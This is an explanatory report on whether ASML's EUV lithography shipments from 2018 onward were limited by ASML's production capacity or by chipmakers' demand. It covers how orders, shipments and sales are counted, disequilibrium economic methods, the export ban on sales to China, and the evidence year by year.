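# Whether EUV lithography shipments have been limited by supply or by chipmaker demand

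## What is an EUV scanner, and what do ASML's figures count?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints microchip patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips. The machine that does the printing is called an EUV scanner, and only ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes it. ASML shipped its first EUV scanner for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, and through 2025 it sold at most a few dozen a year.

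In October 2026 ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) and Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). It is much less clear whether supply also limited the number of scanners in earlier years. The 44 EUV scanners in ASML's 2024 accounts could be as many as ASML was able to build or as many as chipmakers were willing to take, and the figure alone doesn't show which. ASML publishes several similar-sounding figures, so it helps to establish first what this one counts.

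### How a scanner prints a chip

A chipmaker builds chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, the factory (a "fab") lays down a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, projects a pattern onto the film, develops it, and etches away whatever the film no longer covers. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025. In the projection step, the scanner shrinks the image of a master pattern, the mask, onto one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer slightly, and prints again.

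A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. The older generation of scanners uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best work at 193 nanometres (nm) with a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35, so λ / NA is about 143 nm. A standard EUV scanner works at 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, so λ / NA is about 41 nm. At the same k₁, it prints features about 3.5 times smaller.

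The short wavelength makes the machine very difficult to build. Almost everything, including air and glass, absorbs light at 13.5 nm, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and be focused by mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by vaporising droplets of tin. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the lasers, and ASML depends heavily on both, as Heise's *Lithography systems* (2026) noted in its coverage of the first-quarter results.

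DUV scanners can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows if the chipmaker uses multi-patterning, which splits one layer across several exposures, each with its own mask. This adds process steps, requires more masks and tends to lower the share of working chips. EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure. For some layers, then, the case for EUV is about cost, and a chipmaker has some room to choose. Chipmakers still print most layers in microchips with DUV and use EUV for the few most intricate ones.

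### The buyers, and the link to AI

Two kinds of chip need EUV, logic and DRAM. Logic chips are processors, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. DRAM is the working memory that feeds data to them. AI systems use a lot of DRAM, much of it in stacks called high-bandwidth memory.

Nearly all EUV scanners go to five companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes logic chips under contract for firms such as Nvidia. Intel makes its own processors and is trying to build up a contract business. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory, and Samsung makes both memory and logic. Chinese chipmakers are not among the buyers because the Dutch government has not licensed exports of EUV scanners to China. ASML's revenue from all products is also concentrated, with South Korea accounting for 45 percent of it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heise. With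 five main buyers and a few dozen EUV scanners a year, a change in one company's plans can noticeably alter the annual count.

A chipmaker needs more EUV scanners if it processes more wafers or uses EUV on more layers of each wafer. Both were happening in 2026. On ASML's July investor call, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that logic makers were adding capacity for several process generations at once, and that DRAM makers were both expanding their fabs and replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures (ASML, 2026).

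The current standard EUV scanner can process 220 wafers an hour at its full specification. If it runs 80 percent of the time and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures (both round numbers for illustration), it makes about 1.5 million exposures a year, enough for roughly 6,400 wafers a month. Real output would be lower, since chipmakers often run scanners more slowly than the specification to get a cleaner pattern.

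This is why people who study AI takeoff pay attention to ASML. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, most likely because AI systems do much of the research themselves. Extra computing power could then be worth almost any price. AI software can improve in weeks, but a new fab still needs scanners, and if ASML can only build so many, the scanners may limit the output of advanced chips and therefore the growth of computing power. Chipmakers could loosen this limit by moving production from phones to AI or getting more output from the machines they own. If ASML was already building as many scanners as it could, past shipments help indicate its maximum output, but if chipmakers simply did not want more machines, that maximum could be well above anything on record.

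### Low-NA and High-NA

ASML sells two types of EUV scanner. The standard type, called Low-NA here, has a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33 and is sold as the NXE. The newer and more expensive High-NA type has an NA of 0.55 and is sold as the EXE. By the Rayleigh formula, raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40 percent, from about 13 nm to about 8 nm when the process factor k₁ is 0.32.

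Counting EUV scanners is complicated because the number of Low-NA scanners that one High-NA scanner can replace varies by layer. ASML (2026) told investors in April that chipmakers had shown cases, in both logic and DRAM, where one High-NA exposure replaces a process that takes three or four Low-NA exposures. The latest High-NA model processes 175 wafers an hour. A Low-NA scanner that processes 220 wafers an hour finishes 73 an hour if it has to print a layer three times, and 55 if it has to print it four times. On such layers, one High-NA scanner matches the output of 2.4 to 3.2 Low-NA scanners. These are the layers that suit High-NA best, and where Low-NA needs only one exposure, the High-NA scanner is slower.

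So far this has little effect on the totals, because ASML recorded sales of only two High-NA scanners in the first quarter of 2026 and one in the second. Chipmakers have mostly used these scanners for development, but by mid-July 2026 Intel was using them for certain layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors, which it was making in high volume and already shipping to customers, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel had qualified those layers on both types of scanner.

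### Orders, shipments and sales

A scanner passes through ASML's figures several times, often in different years. The terms are easy to mix up:

- Net bookings are the value of new orders in a period. Asianet Newsable defines them as customer orders minus cancellations and other adjustments.
- The backlog is the value of all accepted orders that have not yet become sales.
- Lead time runs from the order to the delivery. For an EUV scanner it is usually a year or more.
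- A shipment happens when the scanner leaves ASML's factory.
- A recognised system is a scanner that ASML has counted as sold in its accounts.
- A pushout is a customer's postponement of a delivery that it has already ordered or planned.

ASML also treats systems "ordered, shipped and recognized in revenue" as separate quantities in the list of risks at the end of its investor transcripts. The list mentions pushouts alongside cancellations and delays.

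By July 2026 chipmakers had already placed a significant number of Low-NA orders for 2028. These orders show how early chipmakers wanted a place in the queue, but they are not evidence that ASML needs two years to build a scanner.

ASML can usually recognize the revenue from a scanner when it ships, as long as the machine has passed its factory tests. ASML assembles the scanner, tests it in its own cleanroom, takes it apart and sends it to the customer, where engineers put it back together.

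When chipmakers were in a hurry, ASML skipped part of the factory testing, shipped the scanner early and left the final tests for the customer's fab. ASML called this fast shipment. The chipmaker got its scanner sooner, but ASML could not count the sale until the customer had formally accepted the machine, so a scanner shipped late in the year might not appear in sales until the next year's accounts.

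In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker orders a scanner in March 2021, ASML ships it in early November 2022, and the chipmaker accepts it in February 2023. The order counts toward net bookings for early 2021, and the lead time from order to shipment is 20 months. The scanner counts as a 2022 shipment and a 2023 sale, and it stays in the backlog until February 2023, three months after it shipped.

Suppose the chipmaker had instead asked in mid-2022 to take delivery in 2024. The order would still stand, so neither net bookings nor the backlog would fall at that point. The pushout would appear only as one fewer shipment in 2022, or not at all if ASML gave the slot to another buyer. The backlog can therefore stay steady even when demand weakens considerably.

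### The yearly counts

The table shows how many EUV scanners ASML recognised as sold each year, according to its annual reports. ASML shipped the first High-NA machine at the end of 2023, and the table includes these machines from 2024.

| Year | EUV systems recognised | Low-NA | High-NA | Shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 18 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 26 | 26 | 0 | |
| 2020 | 31 | 31 | 0 | |
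| 2021 | 42 | 42 | 0 | |
| 2022 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 54 shipped, 14 more than recognised |
| 2023 | 53 | 53 | 0 | Recognised count includes scanners shipped in 2022 |
| 2024 | 44 | 42 | 2 | |
| 2025 | 48 | 44 | 4 | |
| 2026 (plan) | | | | About 65 Low-NA, High-NA not included |

Fast shipment had its largest effect in 2022, when ASML shipped 54 scanners but recognised revenue on only 40, down from 42 the year before. About a quarter of the year's shipments had not yet been recognised when it ended. The 53 recognised in 2023 overstates that year's output because it includes scanners shipped in 2022. The recognised count therefore shows growth in 2023 that took place at the factory in 2022.

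The 48 EUV systems ASML recognised as sales in 2025 include 44 Low-NA (NXE) and four High-NA (EXE) systems, compared with 42 and two in 2024. The 2026 plan of about 65 covers only Low-NA, so the fairer comparison is with the 44, which gives an increase of 48 percent. Comparing it with all 48 systems would give 35 percent. The fairer comparison is still inexact, because the 44 are recognised sales and the 65 are expected shipments.

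In April 2026, ASML was aiming for at least 60 Low-NA scanners that year. By July, finance chief Roger Dassen expected to ship around 65. In a press release the same day, ASML (2026) gave 65 as its Low-NA capacity for the year. ASML used one number for both expected shipments and capacity, although the two can differ.

Some larger totals in ASML's publications mostly count equipment other than EUV machines. The 2025 annual report gives 535 systems sold, including measuring and inspection equipment. Without that equipment, the total is 327 lithography systems, of which 279 are DUV machines. The quarterly headline numbers for 2026, such as the 86 new lithography systems in the second quarter, also combine EUV and DUV machines.

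A scanner count also misses changes in scanner speed. ASML's previous Low-NA model handled 160 wafers an hour. If all 53 scanners of 2023 had been that model, together they could have printed about 8,500 wafers an hour. The 44 Low-NA scanners of 2025, at 220 wafers an hour each, could print about 9,700. So the number of machines fell by 17 percent, while the printing capacity they added may have risen by 14 percent. The actual mix of models was more varied, but the added capacity probably did rise.

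Chipmakers can also get some extra EUV capacity without adding to the count of new scanners, because ASML can speed up scanners already in their fabs. ASML books the income from this work as service and upgrade sales. Dassen wrote in the annual report that upgrades to the current Low-NA model had shifted a substantial part of EUV system revenue into that category in 2025. A modest number of new scanners therefore does not by itself mean that demand for EUV is low.

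### What ASML no longer publishes

Until the end of 2025, ASML's quarterly results included net bookings and how much of them came from EUV. In the third quarter of 2025, EUV made up €3.6 billion of the €5.4 billion in net bookings, Asianet Newsable reported. ASML stopped reporting bookings with its results for the first quarter of 2026. Heise said that bookings had contributed significantly to swings in ASML's share price, and that the charts breaking down new orders were also gone. The results table for the second quarter lists sales, systems sold, profit and cash, but no orders.

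ASML still reports its sales, but it no longer reports how much chipmakers ordered in a given quarter, how much of that was for EUV, or how the orders divided between logic and memory. It did publish its backlog for the end of 2025. If it keeps doing so every year, readers can estimate a year's net bookings by adding the change in the backlog to that year's system sales. But this gives only one figure a year for all products together, so strong EUV orders in other quarters, or a surge in DUV orders, could hide a weak quarter for EUV.

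ASML now describes its orders only in general terms. In July 2026 it called its order intake "extremely strong" and said that orders already covered nearly all of its Low-NA supply for 2027. The October warning of a shortage fits with that. But without regular bookings figures, it is harder to separate supply from demand. Lead times are a year or more, so a drop in orders takes about that long to reach the sales figures, and bookings were the only regular figure that would have shown it sooner.

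## How can a supply limit be told apart from weak demand?

Economists faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when they tried to estimate supply and demand in markets where the price does not balance the two. In a textbook market, a shortage pushes the price up until some buyers drop out and the rest can get what they want. But when ASML can't supply EUV scanners to all its customers, some have to wait. ASML announced a shortage in October 2026, which would not have existed if the price had cleared the market.

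### The smaller of two numbers

In such a market, the number of units sold is the smaller of what buyers want and what the seller can deliver:

Q = min(D, S)

Here Q is the number of scanners ASML ships in a year, D is the number chipmakers would take that year at the going price, and S is the number ASML could deliver. Only Q is published. Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, described the problem this causes: without equilibrium, an economist can't treat the quantity traded as a measure of both demand and supply. Nelson and Maddala (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, used models with three equations, one for demand, one for supply, and one that sets the quantity traded equal to the smaller of the two.

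The rule does not fit every market. Maddala (1979), in *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation*, pointed out that it assumes some mechanism rations scarce goods among buyers. On a futures exchange with price limits, trading stops when the price would have to go past the limit. When a government supports farm prices by buying the surplus, both supply and demand can be observed. Scanners look like a rationing case, since chipmakers queue for them and nobody buys the ones they turn down.

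An invented example shows how badly a count can mislead:

| | Capacity (S) | Demand (D) | Shipped (Q) | Idle capacity | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 65 | 90 | 65 | 0 | 25 |

Shipments rise by 44 percent, while capacity grows by only 8 percent and demand doubles. If capacity grows by another five scanners in year 3, ASML can ship at most 70, however many chipmakers want. Someone who sees only the shipments might draw a line through 45 and 65 and predict 85. That line tracks neither demand nor capacity, because demand set shipments in year 1 and capacity set them in year 2.

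The number of scanners shipped in a year is the smaller of the number ASML could supply and the number chipmakers would take, so it sets a minimum for both. ASML shipped 54 in 2022, so it could supply at least 54 that year and chipmakers would take at least 54, but the count doesn't set an upper limit on either.

Counting different machines together can also hide what limits shipments of each. Suppose ASML can build 60 Low-NA and 10 High-NA scanners, and chipmakers want 70 Low-NA and three High-NA. ASML ships 60 Low-NA scanners, limited by supply, and three High-NA scanners, limited by demand, for a total of 63. Total capacity is 70 and total demand is 73, so the formula applied to the totals would give 70. The distortion is small because few High-NA scanners have been sold so far, but it is a reason to look at Low-NA separately.

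### Ready capacity, planned capacity and lags

The S in the formula is ready capacity, the yearly output ASML could deliver now with its current staff, parts and factory space. Planned capacity is the output it is preparing to reach by a given date, which can be much higher. ASML gave its Low-NA capacity for 2026 as 65 scanners. It had planned to reach 110 EUV scanners a year by 2028 and was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report from October 2026. That plan would not have helped a chipmaker that wanted a 66th Low-NA scanner in 2026.

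A scanner needs optics, other parts, trained staff and cleanroom space, so whichever is scarcest sets the ready capacity. In the risk section of its annual report, ASML (2025) wrote that the production capacity of Zeiss, its only supplier of optics, limits the number of lithography systems it can make. In October 2026, however, Fouquet told investors that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. The annual report is weak evidence about any particular year, because it also warns both that ASML may fall short of customer demand and that it may end up with too much capacity, and a company can include both warnings no matter how many orders it has.

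ASML's production capacity also depends on how much demand it previously expected. Adding capacity takes time because ASML has to get permits, put up buildings and train people, and its suppliers have to invest too. The first phase of its Eindhoven expansion is not due to open until 2029.

In the invented example, suppose ASML had planned to raise capacity from 60 scanners to 80 in year 2. After it shipped only 45 in year 1, ASML and its suppliers slowed their hiring and raised capacity only to 65. Demand then jumped to 90. ASML's capacity is the limit in year 2, and chipmakers would report a shortage, but 15 of the 25 missing scanners are the result of weak orders the year before.

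Something like this may have happened in 2026. ASML reported that its outlook for that year strengthened significantly only in the last months of 2025, as makers of advanced logic and DRAM brought forward their expansion plans. This left ASML little time to order more parts for 2026. Its output during a shortage that follows a weak period therefore reflects what it had prepared for, which may be well below what it could have built with a better forecast and more notice.

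### What statistics can do

Economists have methods for working out which side was the limit in each period. The most general one starts with an equation for demand and an equation for supply, each driven by things the researcher can observe, plus a random error. If the two errors are independent, the likelihood of seeing a given quantity Q is

L(Q) = f_D(Q) × P(S > Q) + f_S(Q) × P(D > Q)

where f_D and f_S are the probability densities of demand and supply. The first term covers the case in which demand was exactly Q and supply was higher. The second covers the reverse. The researcher looks for the coefficients that make the whole series of observed quantities most likely, and can then calculate how probable it is that each period was short of supply. Nobody has to label the periods in advance, and ready-made software does the sorting, as RDocumentation describes.

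Price changes can help show whether supply or demand is limiting sales. In two of the four methods that Jaffee and Fair developed, a rising price marks a period of excess demand, so the quantity sold lies on the supply curve. A falling price marks excess supply, so the quantity sold lies on the demand curve. Their fourth method uses the size of the price change to estimate the gap between supply and demand. They tried all four on the American housing and mortgage market.

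ASML's figures suit these methods poorly. They provide only eight yearly counts, from 2018 to 2025, fast shipment moved some sales from one year to another, and the price of a scanner varies by model. An economic model with several coefficients each for supply and demand could fit eight points in many ways. The shortcut also assumes that price responds to the shortage. *The Asymptotic Properties of a Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Hartley and Mallela, 1977) deals with prices set from outside the market, which can stay stable despite a large shortage or surplus. The remaining option is to look for other traces that a shortage or a slack period would leave.

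### Signs of a shortage and signs of slack

| Sign | If supply is the limit | If demand is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output against plan | ASML ships all it can build, and buyers ask for more | ASML ships less than it prepared for |
| Lead times | Lengthen | Shorten |
| Backlog | Grows | Shrinks |
| Unsold inventory | Low, since every finished scanner has a buyer | Scanners or parts pile up |
| Pushouts | Another buyer takes the slot | The slot stays empty |
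| Prices | Rise for the same model | Stay flat or fall |
| Prepayments | ASML can ask for more | ASML has to ask for less |
| Rationing | ASML defers or turns away orders | ASML accepts every order it can get |

Comparing ASML's output with its plan can mislead. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020) reported that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, expected in January 2020 to ship 35 EUV scanners that year. ASML recognised sales of 31. Late parts, late customers or the timing of sales in the accounts could explain the shortfall. Meeting the plan is also ambiguous, because ASML sets the plan with its expected orders in mind. If it ships exactly what it planned, its factory may have been full, or it may have correctly foreseen modest demand.

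Lead times can lengthen without any rise in demand. ASML noted that its components take longer to arrive as its products become more complex. Chipmakers can also lengthen lead times by ordering early to secure a place in the queue.

The direction of the backlog is more useful than its size, because a company with two years of orders can still be getting fewer new orders each quarter, and postponed orders stay in the total. But the backlog can also stop growing when demand is strongest. In October 2026 ASML was holding off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. KSL reported that Dassen told analysts he did not want to fill those years with early orders and then have to tell a later customer that ASML was sold out. The backlog excludes orders that ASML has declined to accept, so it understates demand in such a period.

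Inventory can rise because demand is weak or because a company is stocking up on parts to build more scanners next year. ASML names excess inventory as a risk of overestimating demand. Telling the two causes apart for EUV requires knowing how much of the stock is finished scanners without a buyer and how much is parts waiting for assembly, which a single inventory figure for the whole company doesn't show.

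A postponed scanner delivery can be a sign of weak demand, and ASML has seen customers scale back capacity they had planned to add. But if another chipmaker takes the delivery slot, shipments don't change and supply may still be the limit. A chipmaker may also want the scanner as much as ever but postpone delivery because its fab isn't finished.

Scanner prices are harder to interpret than housing prices. ASML's newer Low-NA model is 38 percent faster than the one before it, so a chipmaker could pay considerably more per scanner and still pay less per wafer. A higher average price may only mean that ASML sold more of the new model. Sales figures also reflect price changes late, because a price agreed with an order shows up in sales a year or more afterwards. In 2026, for example, ASML expected price increases for 2027 and 2028.

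Large prepayments suggest that buyers are competing for places in the queue, though a seller may also ask for them because it fears cancellations. Dassen described the new down payments as "enough to hurt" if a customer backed out, which fits both explanations.

Rationing is the most direct evidence of a supply limit, since a seller with idle capacity has little reason to turn orders away. But KSL reported that ASML was holding back the orders for 2029 and 2030 partly to check whether customers would be ready for the machines. Rationing also needn't affect every buyer. TSMC, ASML's top customer, said in July 2026 that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, three months before ASML announced a shortage. These statements are consistent, because a large customer that orders early may get everything it asks for while others wait.

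Some combinations of signs are much more informative than any single sign. Longer lead times, a growing backlog and higher prices for an unchanged model would be hard to explain without a shortage, especially if ASML was also deferring orders. Shorter lead times, empty slots and idle staff would point just as clearly to weak demand. In most years the signs will probably be mixed, and then timing helps. Weak demand should reduce orders before it reduces shipments, whereas a production problem cuts shipments while orders hold up.

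### Demand that never becomes an order

Shipments can also stay low when ASML has idle capacity and chipmakers want more scanners but can't place an order. China is the clearest example. The formula hides this case because the unexpressed demand is missing from D as ASML sees it, and also from bookings and the backlog.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one EUV scanner, priced at $120 million, in 2018. By then TSMC had ordered eight, Samsung six, Intel three and the American company GlobalFoundries one, according to DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018). The Dutch government granted an export licence for the SMIC machine, and the United States began a campaign to stop the sale. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. US rules at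 the time covered foreign products in which American parts made up more than 25 percent of the value, but an audit reportedly found that the scanner fell below this threshold, so the officials pressed the Dutch to block the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

The so-called EUV ban is therefore a licence requirement combined with a refusal to grant the licence. The requirement comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member. The EU has its own list of such goods, and the wording in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) covers scanners with a light source "shorter than 193 nm", which includes EUV at 13.5 nm. About a year after the licence lapsed, van Gerven reported in *ASML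 “highly unlikely” to obtain EUV export license to China* that ASML would still sell EUV scanners to Chinese companies if the government let it. In June 2026 ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped one to China.

SMIC's single order is the only direct evidence of how many EUV scanners Chinese chipmakers would have bought, and it is a poor guide to later years. A scanner with its service contracts cost about €150 million, while SMIC made only $134 million in profit in the year it placed the order, according to a Nikkei report reproduced on SemiWiki. SMIC might not have been able to pay without support from the Chinese state.

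Chinese companies have since become very large buyers of equipment other than EUV scanners. Customers in China accounted for 36.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1 percent in 2025, or roughly €10.2 billion and €9.5 billion, and none of those sales were EUV scanners. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Together with SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, the network would have been the world's second-largest buyer, after TSMC.

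If Huawei's network had spent between a tenth and a fifth of that sum on EUV scanners, at $200 million each, it would have bought about four to seven, though those shares are guesses. SMIC and CXMT might have added to that, and ASML recognised revenue on only 44 EUV scanners from all customers that year. But much Chinese spending goes on older kinds of chip that don't need EUV, and some goes on the extra DUV equipment that multi-patterning requires when chipmakers can't get EUV. Chinese demand of several scanners a year by 2024 seems plausible, but nobody outside these companies can give a reliable number.

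The ban's effect on total shipments depends on whether supply or demand was the limit. When other buyers are waiting, the ban changes who gets the scanners but not how many ship. Wennink said in January 2020 that the missing licence would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, because a scanner that couldn't go to one country would go to another. He had good reason to think so, because ASML had taken €6.2 billion of EUV orders in 2019 against €2.8 billion of EUV sales.

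A ban on sales to China reduces shipments in a year when ASML has spare capacity. Suppose Chinese companies had wanted ten scanners in each year of the invented example. Without the ban, ASML would have shipped 55 scanners in year 1 instead of 45, because it had 15 unused production places. It would still have shipped 65 in year 2, when demand already exceeded capacity. A lasting ban probably also lowers capacity in later years, since ASML has little reason to build factory space for orders it does not expect to be allowed to fill.

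## Did supply limit EUV shipments before 2023?

ASML shipped fewer EUV scanners than it had planned in 2018, 2019 and 2020, sometimes because parts reached it late and sometimes because chipmakers weren't ready to take delivery.

| Year | Target | Result | Main reason ASML gave for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 in January, 20 by July | 18 | Production problems and unready customers |
| 2019 | 30 | 26 | Late parts for a new model |
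| 2020 | 35 | 32 shipped, 31 recognised | Unready customers |
| 2021 | About 40 | 42 recognised | No shortfall |
| 2022 | About 55 shipped | 54 shipped, 40 recognised | Almost no shortfall in shipments |

### 2018 to 2020: an unproven machine

The 2018 shortfall is hard to attribute to either supply or demand. *ASML positive on 2019 prospects* (2018) quoted Dassen blaming both production issues and customer readiness, but did not give the number of scanners each had delayed. ASML also raised its output during the year, from three scanners in the first quarter to six in the fourth, so a delay of a few weeks late in the year could have pushed a delivery into 2019.

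The timing of orders is more informative. ASML (2018) told investors in October that it planned to ship 30 scanners in 2019 and expected to have purchase orders for all of them by the end of December. Some of those scanners had therefore not yet been ordered, even though a scanner usually takes a year or more to deliver. Chipmakers who feared a shortage would probably have ordered them sooner.

Wennink said on the same call that ASML could supply about 32 scanners in 2019. It planned only 30 because a faster model, the NXE:3400C, was due in the second half of the year, and customers were "not planning systems, they're planning wafers", so they needed fewer of the faster machines. GlobalFoundries had also stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, and Wennink said its orders could have lifted demand above 30. The 2019 target therefore reflected what chipmakers wanted.

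The scanner was also still immature. The existing model processed 125 wafers an hour, and ASML hoped to have it available for use 88 percent of the time by the end of 2018. For the new model, it aimed for at least 155 wafers an hour and 92 percent availability. At these targets, after allowing for downtime, the old model would average about 110 wafers an hour and the new one about 143, or 30 percent more.

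A better scanner could raise or lower demand for machines. A chipmaker with a fixed wafer plan would need about a quarter fewer of them, but cheaper exposures would make EUV worth using on more layers and, for the first time, in DRAM. ASML had capacity to build 40 scanners in 2020, and Wennink said that selling them all would depend on how well the new model performed. The technology's immaturity therefore held down shipments in this period partly by making chipmakers slow to adopt EUV.

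Supply limited EUV shipments in 2019. Demand rose sharply that year, and in the third quarter chipmakers ordered 23 scanners while ASML shipped seven. ASML had planned to ship 30 scanners in 2019 but shipped 26. It had to move the other four deliveries from the fourth quarter into 2020 because certain modules for the new model were a few weeks late (ASML, 2019). A module is a large section of the scanner, such as the optics, and most modules come from suppliers.

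In 2020 customers were again the cause of delays. The target of 35 included the four late scanners, and Wennink had said that ASML could build more but was being cautious after the delays of 2019. In October ASML (2020) still planned to build all 35, but warned that a few might not ship until early 2021 because of how quickly customers were starting new production processes and getting their fabs ready. It had shipped 23 by October and shipped nine more by the end of December, for a total of 32.

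Orders had also weakened. After one customer delayed its next process generation, ASML booked a net four EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2020, compared with 23 a year earlier. Chipmakers were still pressing for more EUV wafers, but according to Wennink they wanted the increase to come first from more reliable scanners and only then from additional capacity. The best DUV scanners were running 98 to 99 percent of the time, while some EUV scanners were still below 90 percent.

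### 2021: parts that ASML had stopped ordering

In January 2020, ASML expected a very different 2021, in which EUV sales would depend on how many systems it could make. It was preparing capacity for 45 to 50, and Wennink told investors on that month's call that he had little doubt orders would fill it (ASML, 2020).

In mid-2020, two large customers cut their plans for 2021. One was a contract chipmaker whose main customer for its next generation of chips had been blacklisted, and the other had delayed its roadmap by a year. ASML told its suppliers that it would need fewer lenses and lasers. By the end of 2020 the customers wanted the scanners after all, but suppliers start making modules about 20 months before a scanner is installed at the customer's fab (ASML, 2021). ASML had the staff and floor space in Veldhoven to assemble 50 scanners in 2021, but not enough modules. Wennink called this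 "supply chain limitations by design".

The Elec (2021) reported that ASML had set a target of 40 EUV systems for 2021. ASML told investors that it might manage one or two more, but that five or ten more would be impossible. It recognised revenue on 42. This is good evidence of a supply limit because ASML described the limit in January and the year's result matched it closely. ASML was also "in essence sold out", and when one customer gave up planned deliveries, others took them.

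The 42 scanners shipped still may not have been the most that ASML and its suppliers could have built. ASML had ordered some modules beyond what customers said they needed in late 2020, but it chose not to pay for enough to build 45 to 50 scanners. It might have shipped several more if customers had placed firmer orders in 2020, or if it had been willing to take more of the risk itself.

### 2022: more demand than ASML could meet

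By January 2022 the shortage extended to ASML's other machines. Net bookings for all products had risen from €11.3 billion in 2020 to €26.2 billion in 2021, and ASML (2022) said that demand for its systems exceeded its production capacity. On that month's investor call, Wennink put demand at around 40 percent above the company's maximum capacity (ASML, 2022). His figure included machines that customers wanted but hadn't ordered because ASML had no capacity for them.

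If the 40 percent gap applied equally to EUV, chipmakers would have taken about 77 scanners in 2022, when ASML planned to ship 55. But the figure covered all of ASML's technology and Wennink singled out DUV, so the gap for EUV could have been much smaller.

ASML's suppliers were also short of microchips and other components. ASML set up a "scarcity center" to track down the missing parts, often only a few hundred or a few thousand of a given type. Wennink said the shortage had not eased, but ASML had become better at managing it. The shortage most clearly hurt DUV. ASML's 2021 sales outside EUV were about €800 million below its expectation, and higher EUV sales helped make up the difference. The parts shortage is therefore weaker evidence that supply limited EUV shipments than it first appears.

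The fire at ASML's Berlin factory just after New Year 2022 probably also had little or no effect on EUV shipments. The factory makes optical components, and the fire damaged part of the area that produces wafer clamps, a module in EUV scanners. ASML could not at first say how much this would affect EUV customers, but by 19 January it expected no significant effect on the year's output. It shipped 54 EUV scanners that year, against a plan of about 55.

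Fast shipment is better evidence of pressure on the factory, because skipping tests freed cleanroom space for the next scanner. ASML expected this practice to delay revenue from six EUV scanners until 2023, but the number was 14. In October, ASML (2022) expected fast shipments to defer about €2.2 billion of revenue for all products into 2023, roughly twice what it had hoped for in January. A company with idle cleanrooms would have had less reason to do this on such a scale. But fast shipment doesn't prove a shortage by itself, because ASML had also shipped four scanners without factory acceptance tests in the second quarter of 2020, when demand for the following year was about to weaken.

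### The November 2022 capacity plan

In November, ASML (2022) responded to the shortage with plans for a much larger expansion, which would raise annual capacity to 90 EUV systems by 2025–2026 and 20 High-NA systems by 2027–2028. The 90 refers to Low-NA systems, since High-NA has its own target. Ninety a year would be two-thirds more than the 54 EUV scanners shipped in 2022.

The plan set a target for capacity and didn't oblige ASML to ship 90 scanners or chipmakers to buy them. In January Wennink had explained that ASML works out a capacity figure from its customers' investment plans, asks key suppliers such as Zeiss, Trumpf and the Dutch manufacturer VDL to confirm that they can match it, and then starts construction. Most of what ASML spends on a scanner goes to suppliers, so much of the expansion has to happen at their factories. Suppliers need to add space, equipment and staff well before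 anyone has ordered the last of the 90 scanners.

If demand falls short, someone has to pay for the idle capacity. ASML said it would prepare for cyclical demand and share "risks and rewards fairly with all stakeholders", but did not explain how in its announcement. It can limit the cost by ordering modules for fewer scanners than its buildings could handle, as it did in 2020. But if demand then recovered suddenly, ASML would have finished cleanrooms and too few parts.

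Wennink was willing to accept some overcapacity because, he said, ASML was the only supplier of some of these machines and he didn't want to keep pushing unmet demand from one year to the next. The plan is therefore decent evidence that ASML believed the shortage was real, though the plan also relied on forecasts that outsiders doubted. In *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) criticised ASML's assumption that a fifth of the wafer capacity added between 2025 and 2030 would be inefficient because governments wanted their own chip production and more foundries were competing. They saw a "massive risk" to ASML's long-term guidance. Their criticism concerns demand later in the decade and has little bearing on whether chipmakers wanted more than 54 scanners in 2022.

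### Were the orders inflated?

To secure a place in the queue during a general chip shortage, buyers may ask for more than they need. Chipmakers could overstate their plans for EUV scanners and cut them later, although they couldn't order the same scanner from a second supplier because only ASML makes it. In January 2022, a Citi analyst asked Wennink about double ordering. Wennink replied that the chip industry would roughly double in size by the end of the decade and that he was comfortable with some temporary overcapacity. He didn't describe any check that would catch an inflated order.

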